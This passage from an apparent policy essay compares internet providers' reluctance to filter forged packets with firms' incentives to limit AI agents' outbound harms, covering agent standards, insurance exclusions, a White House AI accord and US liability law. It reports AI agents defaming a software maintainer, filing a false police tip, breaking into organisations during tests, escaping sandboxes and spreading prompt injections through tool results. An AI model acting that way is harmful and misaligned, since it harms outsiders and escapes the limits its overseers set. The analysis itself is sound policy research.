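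Still, about three quarters of tested networks showed no gap. Lone and colleagues call it remarkable that so many comply when others receive the benefit. Some of the protection is a by-product of equipment that providers and customers bought for other reasons. Home routers that let several devices share one address were introduced because addresses were scarce, but they also often block or rewrite forged packets. In eleven months of Spoofer tests, forged packets escaped from 6.2% of the addresses behind such a router and from 13.8% of those that were not. Luckie and colleagues also found that many customers could send packets only from their own address, mainly because of features in the technical standard for cable broadband.

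Self-interest doesn't fully explain the pattern. A network can also protect itself by filtering packets that arrive from outside but claim to come from inside. Luckie and colleagues found that 67% of IPv4 networks failed to do this in at least one tested part, a far larger share than let forged packets out. Operators may know less about the inbound check after years of campaigns about the outbound one. Since firms can neglect controls that would protect them, their neglect of controls that protect others isn't always a calculated choice.

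### Which providers filter

Lone and colleagues studied 334 internet providers and found gaps in source address validation at 250. They used a regression, a statistical model that relates several factors to an outcome, to explain how much of each provider's address space was open to forgery.

Providers that had adopted a separate security measure, which lets other networks check their claims to own addresses, had roughly 30% less open address space. Providers with more machines that attackers could use for amplification had more open space. Both results suggest that some providers generally take more care over security problems that affect outsiders. Bigger providers, whose more complicated networks make filtering harder, also had more open space, while providers in countries with more developed digital infrastructure had less.

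Revenue and subscription prices made no significant difference, although the researchers lacked these figures for 68 companies. This suggests that richer providers don't necessarily spend more on protecting others. The model explained about half the variation, but its results are correlations, so they can't show that simplifying a network would lead its operator to filter.

Lone and colleagues could prove a gap in filtering only where a test succeeded. At the median company, the proven gap covered about 0.1% of its addresses, though the true gap was probably larger. 149 companies filtered in some parts of their networks but not others, so many providers had at least started filtering. Luckie and colleagues heard from operators who believed they had deployed the filter everywhere but had not checked every part of their network. New equipment generally arrives with the filter switched off,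 so upgrades can also open new gaps.

### Telling operators about their gaps

Telling operators about a gap might be an easy remedy if they do not know about it. Between 2016 and 2018 the Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed its test, with no visible effect on outbound filtering. In April 2018 it began naming failing networks in monthly messages to regional operators' mailing lists. The number of fixes it detected rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5, and Luckie and colleagues concluded that public notification worked better. But their study had no comparison group, and in Brazil, where fixes rose sharply, another organisation was training operators at the same time.

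Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, ran a randomised trial with internet providers. They searched the internet for faulty home routers that pass on a query without replacing the sender's address. The forwarded packet then carries a false source address, and if it leaves the provider's network, the provider has not filtered it. They found 2,320 providers in 118 countries that had let such packets out, and randomly assigned each to one of eight treatments or to a control group that received no message.

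The treatments differed in who delivered the message and what it said:

- The researchers emailed the operator privately.
- They asked the country's computer emergency response team to forward the message.
- NIC.br, a trusted internet body in Brazil, emailed Brazilian operators itself.
- The researchers named the operator on a public mailing list.

The private and forwarded messages came in three versions. One described only the problem and how to fix it. Another added that 75% of operators already filtered. The third asked the operator to filter in return for the protection it received from other networks' filtering. The researchers sent the messages in October 2020, sent a reminder in December to operators who had not fixed the gap, and kept checking until the end of February.

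| Message | Operators whose gap disappeared |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 112 of 345 (32.5%) |
| Problem and instructions only | 206 of 637 (32.3%) |
| "Return the favour" | 175 of 539 (32.5%) |
| "75% already filter" | 150 of 472 (31.8%) |

The messages made almost no difference. Some gaps disappeared only because a faulty router was switched off or replaced, so 32% overstates how many operators began to filter. Random assignment should spread this error evenly across the groups.

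Only the public mailing list in Brazil produced a significant improvement, and it was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers discounted the result because they had made so many comparisons. With twelve treatment groups, five in Brazil and seven elsewhere, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46% even if no message had any effect, assuming the tests were independent.

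The trial could have missed a modest effect. For the plain message, the margin of error ran from 18% fewer to 20% more fixes than in the control group. Outside Brazil, the researchers had to assign whole countries to the forwarded messages and the mailing lists, which weakens those comparisons. Even so, the results cast doubt on the earlier conclusion that public naming had doubled the number of fixes.

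A follow-up survey suggests that the messages failed because most operators already knew about the problem. Of the 32 operators who answered, 90% knew that they had not deployed the filter. When asked why they had not, 30% said they lacked the technical knowledge, 30% said they lacked the time, and 18% said they feared downtime or slower service. These percentages are rough because fewer than 2% of the operators contacted replied.

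### What a public pledge changed

In 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, began building support for Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a set of good practices to which participating networks publicly commit. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 participating organisations said they were committed to source address validation.

Luckie and colleagues used Spoofer tests to check whether networks kept those commitments. In tests run without an address-sharing router, 11% of 99 participating networks let forged packets out, compared with 30.5% of networks in general. But MANRS asks applicants to submit such a test, so operators probably ran many of these from parts of their networks they had prepared. Tests from behind an address-sharing router more likely came from ordinary visitors, and in those, 25% of 108 participating networks let forged packets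 out, compared with 22% of all networks. Luckie and colleagues concluded that networks that made the commitment were no more likely than others to block forged packets.

Lone and colleagues were more hopeful about MANRS in 2020, because only 16 of the 250 access companies with gaps had joined it. But that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies without gaps had joined. MANRS also produced a guide to filtering, which 73% of the operators in the later survey considered sufficient, though it covered routers from only two makers. MANRS had 588 participants by the end of 2020. It may have helped operators who already wanted to filter, but in 2019 a network's membership was not good evidence that it filtered.

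Pressure from governments had no clearer effect. The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities that applied for certain network grants to address the filter in their plans. Luckie and colleagues found gaps in filtering at three of 22 recipients and at none of ten comparison institutions, but with so few institutions they could not have detected a small benefit. They also heard that the US government had been close to requiring the filter for cloud services it buys, until cloud providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". This account is anecdotal, though the researchers note that many cloud providers also sell protection against the attacks the filter would prevent.

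### Blocking outgoing mail on port 25

Access providers have been more willing to block another kind of outgoing traffic, email sent from homes through port 25. Mail servers use this numbered channel to pass messages to each other, but an infected home computer can also use it to send spam directly to strangers' mail servers. The computer's owner seldom needs port 25, because ordinary mail programs log in to the owner's mail company through a different port. A provider can therefore block port 25 for homes without stopping people's normal email.

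Many access providers do this, and large cloud hosts such as AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure restrict the port by default for many of their customers. The practice seems to have spread further than source address validation, but the Spoofer tests cannot confirm this because they do not cover mail.

Blocklists gave providers a stronger reason to act against spam. A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that have sent spam, and many mail servers refuse messages from any address on it. If a provider does little about spam, the list may include a whole range of the provider's addresses. Innocent customers in that range then have their mail refused, and they complain or leave. Lone and colleagues describe this harm to providers and contrast it with forged packets, which rarely harm the provider.

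As an invented example, suppose a control costs a provider $20,000 a year and saves outsiders $300,000. A provider that expects to pay none of the outsiders' losses will decline it. Now suppose that without the control, the provider ends up on a blocklist and 200 business customers worth $500 a year each move to a rival. The provider loses $100,000 a year in revenue, so it has a good reason to buy the control even though no outsider has sued or complained.

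Blocklists work for mail partly because the sender's address is hard to fake. Two mail servers have to exchange several packets before a message can pass, and a sender using a false address would never receive the replies it needs. An amplification attack needs no reply, so the attacker can use a false address. When addresses are easy to forge, a blocklist can punish the wrong party. In April 2019 an attacker scanned the internet with forged addresses belonging to large US banks. Blocklists then included the banks, and people whose security software used the lists could not reach the banks.

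Port 25 blocking spread partly because of blocklists, but also because it is easier to carry out than source address validation. A provider can block the port for every home customer with one rule, but to validate source addresses it must know which addresses each customer may use. Providers can unblock the port for the few customers who run mail servers at home and ask for it.

Cloud hosts have another reason to restrict the port by default. They rent the same addresses to one customer after another, so the next customer can inherit a spammer's bad reputation. Blocking the port from the start also saves hosts from having to persuade each customer separately, which, judging by the trial, would achieve little.

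### Network operators and firms that deploy agents

A firm deciding whether to cap how many strangers its agent may email is in a similar position to a provider deciding whether to filter forged packets. The recipients get most of the benefit but cannot see whether the firm has a cap. Each sees only one unwanted message, much as the hospital sees only the DNS servers' replies.

Suppliers' defaults could matter for both internet providers and firms that use AI agents. Luckie and colleagues argue that the remaining networks will probably filter only if equipment makers switch the filter on by default. A few suppliers of agent platforms and frameworks could likewise ship a cap on new recipients, as some already ship network allowlists. But making filtering easy has not been enough to get all internet providers to do it. Luckie and colleagues identified 438 tested networks that each relied on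 a single larger provider, which could have filtered their traffic with little risk of dropping legitimate packets. Forged packets still escaped from 21.5% of those networks.

Removing a default may also be easier for an agent's operator than for a cable customer, because OpenClaw's users run the whole program themselves, while the cable company controls much of the equipment that enforces the filter.

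The harms that agents cause are also more varied. Source address validation checks whether a customer may use an address, which a provider can nearly always determine from its own records. No such test covers everything an agent might do. The email to Ana Ruiz looked like an ordinary sales message, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh was a blog post. A default cap could limit bulk email, as port 25 blocking limits spam, but it would not stop a single defamatory message. Even port 25 blocking would not have stopped the AI Village emails, because the agents sent them through Gmail.

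The number of firms that could deploy agents also makes the problem harder. The internet has more than 60,000 separately run networks. The trial's researchers looked up operators' contact addresses in public databases, and about 97% of their emails reached someone, although most of the addresses were only for reporting abuse. Any business can deploy an agent, so the number of deploying firms could reach the millions, and many will have no security staff. Writing to each of them would cost more than writing to network operators and might work no better. But changing a setting in an agent platform may be easier than reconfiguring routers across a network, so the trial's results may be too pessimistic when applied to agents.

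A supplier can restrict a customer's service as well as send a message. Lone and colleagues describe an earlier study in which internet providers quarantined customers whose devices attackers could use to amplify attacks. About 87% of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, although it posed no risk to them and they could easily leave quarantine without fixing it. Some might have fixed it without being quarantined, but the quarantine gave them an immediate reason to act. An agent platform could similarly stop an agent from sending messages after several credible complaints, until the firm corrected the agent's settings.

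Suppliers have more reason to do this if their other customers suffer when one agent misbehaves. If a supplier runs its agents on its own servers, a website may respond to one agent's misbehavior by blocking the supplier's whole range of addresses, and every customer loses access. The supplier then has much the same reason to police its customers as a cloud host has to restrict port 25. Perplexity's Comet reaches websites from each user's own computer, so a site cannot pressure Perplexity this way without also shutting out the user. A blocklist for agents like Comet would need them to have a signed identity, and it would have to let well-behaved agents through. If sites refuse every agent that identifies itself, as Amazon does, a supplier gains no access by controlling its agents better.

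## Standards, customers and insurers

Internet providers have had one short recommendation about forged packets since 2000. Firms that deploy AI agents already have several documents to choose from, most of them published between late 2025 and August 2026. None of these documents is law, but a firm may follow one because it finds the advice sensible or because a customer, auditor or insurer requires it. Other people outside the firm rarely have any say in those requirements.

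### What the documents ask for

Six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It lists more than a hundred practices, including several outbound controls. It says firms should restrict agents to an approved list of tools, write explicit "do-not-do" rules, limit how often agents act and require a person's approval before high-impact actions.

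OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It describes ten risks, such as hijacked goals and misused tools, and suggests remedies for each, including outbound allowlists and ceilings on tool use. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance and putting human checkpoints before actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

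The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved more slowly on agents. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is general and voluntary. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on agent security and started an initiative on agent standards. The reading list in the six agencies' May guidance included NIST's general framework and its work on network security, but no NIST document specific to agents.

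AIUC-1 differs from the rest because a firm can pay to be certified against it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance, launched the standard in 2025. It covers data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. By contrast, Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government describes possible controls and leaves each organisation to choose, because the right choice depends on what the agent does.

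| Document | Status | Outbound controls | Whose loss it mainly names | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of six agencies | Advice, May 2026 | Approved tools, forbidden actions, rate limits, approval for network egress | The organisation's, and national security | Nobody |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Advice, December 2025 | Outbound allowlists, ceilings on tool use, approval of risky actions | The firm's and its users' | Nobody, unless a customer or auditor adopts it |
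| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, January 2026 | Limits on tools and access, human checkpoints | The firm's and its users', with some attention to connected systems | Nobody |
| NIST | General framework in force; work on agents under way in 2026 | None specific to agents in the 2023 framework | Individuals, organisations and society, in general terms | Nobody, for the framework |
| AIUC-1 | Private certification, launched 2025 and revised regularly | Restrictions on unsafe tool calls; disclosure that a system is AI | The customer's, with a section on harm to society | An outside auditor, with repeated tests |
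| Reid and colleagues | Analysis, August 2026 | Narrow tools, exposure limits, caps on actions, identity markers | Organisations', and harms from many agents together | Nobody |

The joint guidance warns of productivity losses, service disruption, privacy breaches and security incidents. In its example scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a firm's procurement agent, an insider gets an agent to delete the firm's firewall logs, and a support agent exposes customers' accounts. Some of these may harm customers and suppliers, but no scenario involves an agent that works as intended and bothers a stranger.

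An appendix comes closer, telling owners to use only components whose risks they understand and accept, "including possible external effects". An owner can accept a risk to itself, but it is less clear that it can accept one on behalf of outsiders, and the guidance does not mention seeking their consent.

### Approval before network egress

The joint guidance recommends that a person approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Of the requirements in the table, approval for network egress looks most likely to protect outsiders, since an agent cannot harm them over the internet without sending something out.

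Taken literally, it would require a person to confirm every outgoing connection. A coding agent may make hundreds of connections while installing software, so a firm will probably approve each destination once and allow later connections to it automatically. The approval step then works like a network allowlist and fails to stop the same harms. The email to Ana Ruiz leaves through the firm's own mail server, which somebody approved long ago, and MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh went out through GitHub.

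The false murder tip shows another gap. Under approval by destination, someone would have decided whether Anthropic's model should open a police website, and could well have said yes because the model's task was to explore web pages. The harm came later, when the model submitted a form on the site.

A firm could instead require approval for individual actions. The guidance tells firms to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and says that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, rather than leaving that to the agent. Classifying by reversibility helps strangers because an email can't be unsent, but classifying by impact helps them only if the firm counts the impact on people outside it.

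Suppose one sales email in 2,000 contains a false claim about a rival, which costs the rival $10,000 and the firm $1,000 in lost goodwill. A reviewer catches 60% of these, and each review costs $2 of staff time. These figures are invented, though 60% is close to what people caught when they judged each action separately in Yan's experiment. If the firm expects to pay the rival nothing, a review saves it $0.30 on average (0.6 × $1,000 / 2,000), so it classifies the email as low impact and sends it unreviewed. A firm that also counted the rival's loss would put the saving at $3.30 and review the email, and either classification is consistent with the guidance.

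NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes one that requires an organisation to detect and block outgoing traffic that threatens external systems. Examples include malicious code and traffic with forged source addresses, which many internet providers neglect to filter. But the control is in none of NIST's three baselines, which are standard selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate and high baselines do include a rule to refuse network traffic by default, which also protects the organisation itself.

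NIST has proposed adapting the catalogue to AI agents. It could add the neglected control to the standard selection for agents, but it would first have to define a threat to an external system more broadly. The present wording covers malicious code but probably not hundreds of sales emails a day.

### Where one firm's reach ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer processes claims with its own software, and that organisation can set the permissions, read the logs and shut the system down. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules, for example in a marketplace whose operator admits only agents that meet its terms. Each organisation controls its own agents but needs the others or the operator to deal with anyone else's. In the third, agents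 meet on the open internet, where no authority can make everyone follow the same rules.

A firm can be in the third setting without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes when a customer sends an agent instead. The firm's own agent then deals with a system the firm does not govern, even though the firm has changed nothing.

They describe two ways to design an agent for the open internet. A firm can give the agent so few tools that it cannot do much damage, which suits a customer-service agent that answers from a fixed set of documents. Or a firm can deploy a more general agent, treat every counterparty as untrusted, and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation where these exist. Several controls for the second design would also protect strangers, including a written policy on whom the agent may deal with and at what stakes, and "circuit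 breakers", which are hard limits on how often the agent acts, how many resources it uses and how often it calls tools.

The tests the report suggests have a narrower purpose. In one, testers play a counterparty and attack the firm's agent. In another, they play the firm's own model and try to escape its limits. No tester plays someone, such as a baker, who has asked the firm not to contact them again. This is partly because the report mainly covers interactions between agents and treats dealings between agents and people as background.

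Measures that protect the firm sometimes protect others too. Reid and colleagues give the example of a compromised tool on a shared server, which returns the expected data with instructions hidden inside. One firm's agent summarises the result and passes it to a partner's agent, and within hours the instructions are running in dozens of organisations. A firm that strips instructions from tool results protects itself and stops passing the attack on, so firms further along the chain benefit without having to negotiate for that protection.

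No firm can solve the identity problem alone. A commercial platform can give identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control, and nobody can compel people who run agents on their own computers to adopt an identity. Some shared infrastructure has appeared for payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network can require this because merchants and banks already depend on the network, but no organisation has an equivalent position in email.

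The open internet also lets small harms add up. If 300 firms each let their agents send Ruiz one polite message a year, she receives nearly one a day, even though each firm keeps to a strict cap. Each firm can respect her refusal, but she would have to write 300 refusals unless the firms shared a list of them.

Firms are still responsible for the controls they can adopt on their own. A firm can cap messages, include a sentence of disclosure and keep a record of refusals without a treaty or registry. Firms that omit these controls in the open setting usually do so because of cost, whatever other agents are doing.

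### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards usually become hard to avoid through purchasing. A large company that wants to buy an agent sends the supplier a security questionnaire, often with questions copied from published guidance. A supplier that cannot answer them may lose the contract or wait months for it. Once many customers ask similar questions, the supplier pays an auditor to examine its controls and shows every customer the same report or certificate. Insurers can then ask for the certificate too. A supplier without one may struggle to sell, even though no government requires it.

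Card payments show how strong this can become. The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses to allow only necessary outgoing traffic from systems that hold card data. Banks impose the standard on shops by contract, and a shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. The control protects cardholders and banks, who lose money when card data leaks. It works because the banks bear part of the loss and can cut the shop off, whereas Ruiz bears a loss from the sales agent but has no contract to cancel.

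A customer can also demand protection for outsiders when harm to them would embarrass the customer. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic asked outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to verify this. Testers who want work from Anthropic now have a reason to protect outsiders. But Anthropic learned of the need only after the break-ins, and most firms that buy a sales agent have never had to explain such an incident to the public.

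Governments are large customers too. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts. Officials say that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is better evidence than exists for most standards, but organisations that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with, and claims mostly reflect the insured firm's own losses. The scheme also requires firewalls to block unauthenticated incoming connections by default, but has no matching rule for outgoing ones.

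The evidence about agents is thinner. Suppliers announce that they have passed an AIUC-1 audit, and the company behind the standard promotes it as a counterpart to SOC 2, the audit report that business customers commonly ask cloud suppliers for. An announcement shows that an auditor was satisfied on a certain date, but not that the supplier changed anything to pass or that its agents harm fewer people afterwards. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* only predicts that organisations will adopt the joint guidance, and the analyst firm also uses the piece to promote its own security framework.

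A certificate for a supplier's product also provides little information about how a customer sets it up. The auditor may test an agent that can write to ten people, and the customer may then connect it to a list of 50,000. Evidence from the internet is discouraging, as networks that publicly committed through MANRS to filtering were no more likely to filter than others. Researchers could test AIUC-1 in a similar way by writing to certified and uncertified firms' agents, asking them to stop writing, and counting how many write again.

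### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers could make firms more careful by charging more to cover poorly controlled agents, but since 2025 many have been deciding whether to cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, the ordinary cover for businesses against claims from other people.

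One version of the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, the kind of harm that an agent does most easily with words. If a company's agent had published the attack on Shambaugh, the company's insurer would probably not have paid his claim under a policy with either exclusion.

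The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. These filings show that insurers want the option to refuse to cover AI risks, but not whether they have refused any.

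Insurers worry especially about many claims at once. Other policyholders' premiums can cover a large mistake by one firm's agent, but they may not be enough if a fault in one model causes ten thousand firms' agents to make the same mistake in a week. Reid and colleagues describe the same danger when agents share a model and therefore its blind spots, and add that on the open internet no firm can tell how widely others rely on that model.

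Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies pay legal costs and damages when a customer or another third party sues over an AI tool that performed worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before agreeing to cover it. The company behind AIUC-1 ties its cover to certification, and in February 2026 the voice-agent supplier ElevenLabs announced insurance of this kind.

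Third-party claims are therefore insurable, but a policy that pays only if an agent performs below its expected standard might not help Ruiz, because the agent that wrote to her performed exactly as the firm intended. Published descriptions of these products focus on wrong answers, harmful output and leaked data. An insurer saves little by requiring a cap on unwanted messages, because the annoyance a cap would prevent rarely leads to a lawsuit.

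The earlier example shows how far insurance can help. The control costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly probability of an incident by four percentage points. An incident costs the firm $500,000 and outsiders $2 million. The chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of attribution is 0.6. Suppose a policy covers both the firm's own loss and claims from outsiders.

| Who pays an established claim | Chance that the victim recovers | Borne share | Yearly saving from the control |
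|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer, always | 1.0 | 0.30 | $44,000 |
| The firm, as in the earlier example | 0.8 | 0.24 | $39,200 |
| A small firm without cover, which often cannot pay | 0.4 | 0.12 | $29,600 |

Reliable insurance makes the control worth its price, and an insurer could require it or offer a discount of up to $44,000. Without cover, a firm too small to pay for the harm it causes has the least reason to be careful. Widespread exclusions may therefore weaken small firms' incentives to be careful, although a rich firm that loses its cover may become more careful because more of its own money is at stake.

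Insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to adopt controls. If an insurer charges every firm the same premium regardless of its controls, an insured firm saves nothing by buying them. Insurers need data on incidents to set premiums properly, and agents have not been in use long enough for much to exist.

The control saves $100,000 across all parties, but even a perfectly informed insurer would value it at $44,000. The insurer pays only for harm that someone detects, traces and proves, so it has no financial reason to prevent the rest.

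### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary promise of 2026 came from AI developers rather than the firms that deploy their products. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

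The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
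- An independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

The first layer of the accord includes an outbound limit. The companies promise to keep their models from hacking into technical systems or using those systems in "unintended" ways. This would cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. It also protects outsiders directly, which few of the documents in the earlier table do as plainly. But the accord doesn't specify how the companies should keep this promise. None of its four layers mentions network allowlists, rate limits or agents that identify themselves.

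The word "unintended" also leaves open whose intentions count. Meta intended its assistant Muse to shop on Amazon, and had declined Amazon's request to keep it out. If the developer's intentions count, Muse complies with the accord despite Amazon's refusal. The Philadelphia tip is a doubtful case for another reason. The model told the police something false, but it did so without hacking anything, by using a public form as its designers expected.

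Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The auditor reports to the company's board. The four layers do not require anyone to publish the findings or notify anyone whose system a model has entered.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. These commitments are easier to check than the original promises because they are definite steps, such as hiring an auditor. The published deadlines leave companies to decide whether the auditor looks at what agents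 did to outsiders.

The accord also covers only part of the market. Perplexity, Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, and neither did the many ordinary businesses that use agents. A signatory could extend some of its commitments to those businesses by building limits into its products, but the accord does not require this. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

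### Fast rules and missing customers

The best argument for voluntary standards is that they can keep up with the technology. OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, and four months later six agencies from five countries had published advice covering most of its users' mistakes, including granting broad permissions and letting it act without approval. Standards bodies can also revise a weak requirement in the next edition. Anthropic published new rules for outside testers about five weeks after the July break-ins, including one that corrected the wording of the failed prompts.

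Voluntary standards can also fit the technology better than a uniform rule. A limit of 50 emails a day suits a sales agent but would be far too low for one that confirms hospital appointments with patients who expect to hear from it. A firm with a detailed standard and a competent auditor can adjust such limits to the task. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe controls largely for this reason.

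Engineers already have many of the tools that such standards call for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use, and finds that fifteen rest on technology that major suppliers already run in production. Most of these are not outbound controls in the narrow sense, and the fifteen count as ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not highly skilled. A voluntary standard reaches only deployers who cooperate. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, ran free software anonymously and had no customer, auditor or insurer to satisfy.

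The more serious objection is that even firms that do cooperate have little commercial reason to meet a standard for how their agents treat strangers. Customers pay for a certificate because it protects their own data, money and uptime. Few would pay extra for a test of how an agent treats strangers, and the strangers who would benefit do not fill in the questionnaires. A supplier that met the tougher standard would therefore carry a cost its rivals avoid. Competition between standards can make this worse if suppliers prefer the certificate that is cheapest to get.

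Buyers who are accountable to outsiders could change that. A city government that buys an agent also represents the residents who receive its messages, and its police may have to read false tips from other people's agents. The city could require that an agent disclose what it is, apply one message limit to all its copies combined, keep a record of people who ask not to be contacted, and give recipients a way to reach a person. Suppliers may resist, as cloud providers reportedly did when the US government considered requiring source address validation. An auditor could easily test the rule on refusals by replying "please don't write to me again" from an ordinary address and waiting to see whether another message arrives.

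## Liability law and regulators

Ana Ruiz has no contract with the firm whose agent emailed her, so she cannot use a certificate or a purchasing rule to make it pay. A court can sometimes order a firm to compensate a stranger, which raises the chance of recovery. A court can also raise the chance of attribution by ordering a company such as GitHub to reveal who holds an account. Regulators can improve detection by demanding records that a victim would never see.

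Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, quotes the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A missing outbound control can be evidence of carelessness, especially if similar firms use it. But American courts seldom award negligence damages for lost money or time without injury to a person or damage to property, and much of the harm agents do is of that kind.

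| Injured outsider | Likely defendant in the US | Main legal ground | Hardest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person an agent defames | Whoever ran the agent | Defamation | Proving fault, or finding an anonymous operator |
| A company whose server an agent enters | The firm that ran the agent | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or negligence | Proving that the firm intended the access, or a loss that negligence law covers |
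| A volunteer swamped by submissions | The firm that ran the agent | Anti-spam law for advertising emails, otherwise very little | Showing a loss that the law recognises |

### A person an agent defames

A person in Scott Shambaugh's position would have to prove that the post made a false statement of fact about him, that other people read it and that the operator was at fault. Calling him insecure is probably opinion, which American law protects. The details that Shambaugh says the agent invented are a better basis for a claim. GitHub, which hosted the post, has a strong defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for material that someone else supplies.

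A private person suing over a false statement usually has to show that the publisher was careless, while a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who lets an agent publish attacks unread looks careless, which strengthens a private person's claim. But if a public figure sues, that operator can say they had no idea the post was false, which is harder to claim after reading and approving it. Requiring approval may therefore increase the operator's legal risk when the victim is a public figure, even though it is the control that protects outsiders best.

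ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. An operator whose agent posts to many readers on a public website, without a warning, would find it harder to make the same argument.

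Shambaugh did not know whom to sue. American courts let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then ask for an order that a host disclose the account holder's details, though many courts first require some evidence that the claim is valid. This could make a victim considerably more likely to identify the operator, but only if the victim is willing to pay a lawyer before knowing whether the operator has any money.

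### A company whose server an agent enters

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, applies more easily to an agent that breaks into a server than to one that shops for a user. The victim of a break-in can count the cost of investigating it and restoring data towards the $5,000 loss it has to show. A court could also more easily find that OpenAI accessed the victim's server, because OpenAI's agents ran on its own machines, while Perplexity's Comet ran on the user's computer.

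The Act is hard to apply to an escaped agent because it punishes intentional access, and a firm whose agent escaped from a sandbox can argue that it meant to contain the agent. The Act also expressly rules out civil suits for negligently designed software. An outbound control therefore helps the firm in court even if it fails, because it is evidence that the firm did not want its agent to reach the victim. That evidence is weaker if the firm learns of one escape and lets the agent continue.

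A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove intent, but does have to show damage that negligence law covers. Deleted records or a disabled server would support a stronger claim than staff time spent checking that nothing is missing. The victim would also have to show that the firm could have foreseen the break-in. A laboratory that tests hacking agents would find this hard to dispute after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, but a bakery whose ordering agent unexpectedly breaks into a supplier's system could dispute it more plausibly.

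### A volunteer swamped by submissions

The US anti-spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, covers emails whose main purpose is advertising. Senders don't need consent in advance, but they must use truthful routing details and subject lines, identify the message as an advertisement, give a postal address and a working way to opt out, and stop within ten business days of an opt-out. The law makes no exception for software, so the inventory firm in the earlier example has to keep its agent from writing to people who have opted out. Policy B's list of refusals is therefore partly a legal requirement, but the Act doesn't require its opt-in rule or daily cap.

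However, Ruiz cannot sue under the Act, because only regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers can. A regulator can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 per email, far above any recipient's loss, but it must first notice the firm and decide the case is worth bringing.

A maintainer who receives fifty bad pull requests has less legal recourse than Ruiz, because a proposed code change is not an advertising email. It is also not a break-in if the project invites the public to submit changes. Another possible claim in American law is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, but the California Supreme Court limited its use against unwanted messages in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of Intel's staff. The court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers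 nor impaired how they worked, and the time employees spent on them did not count as harm to the computers.

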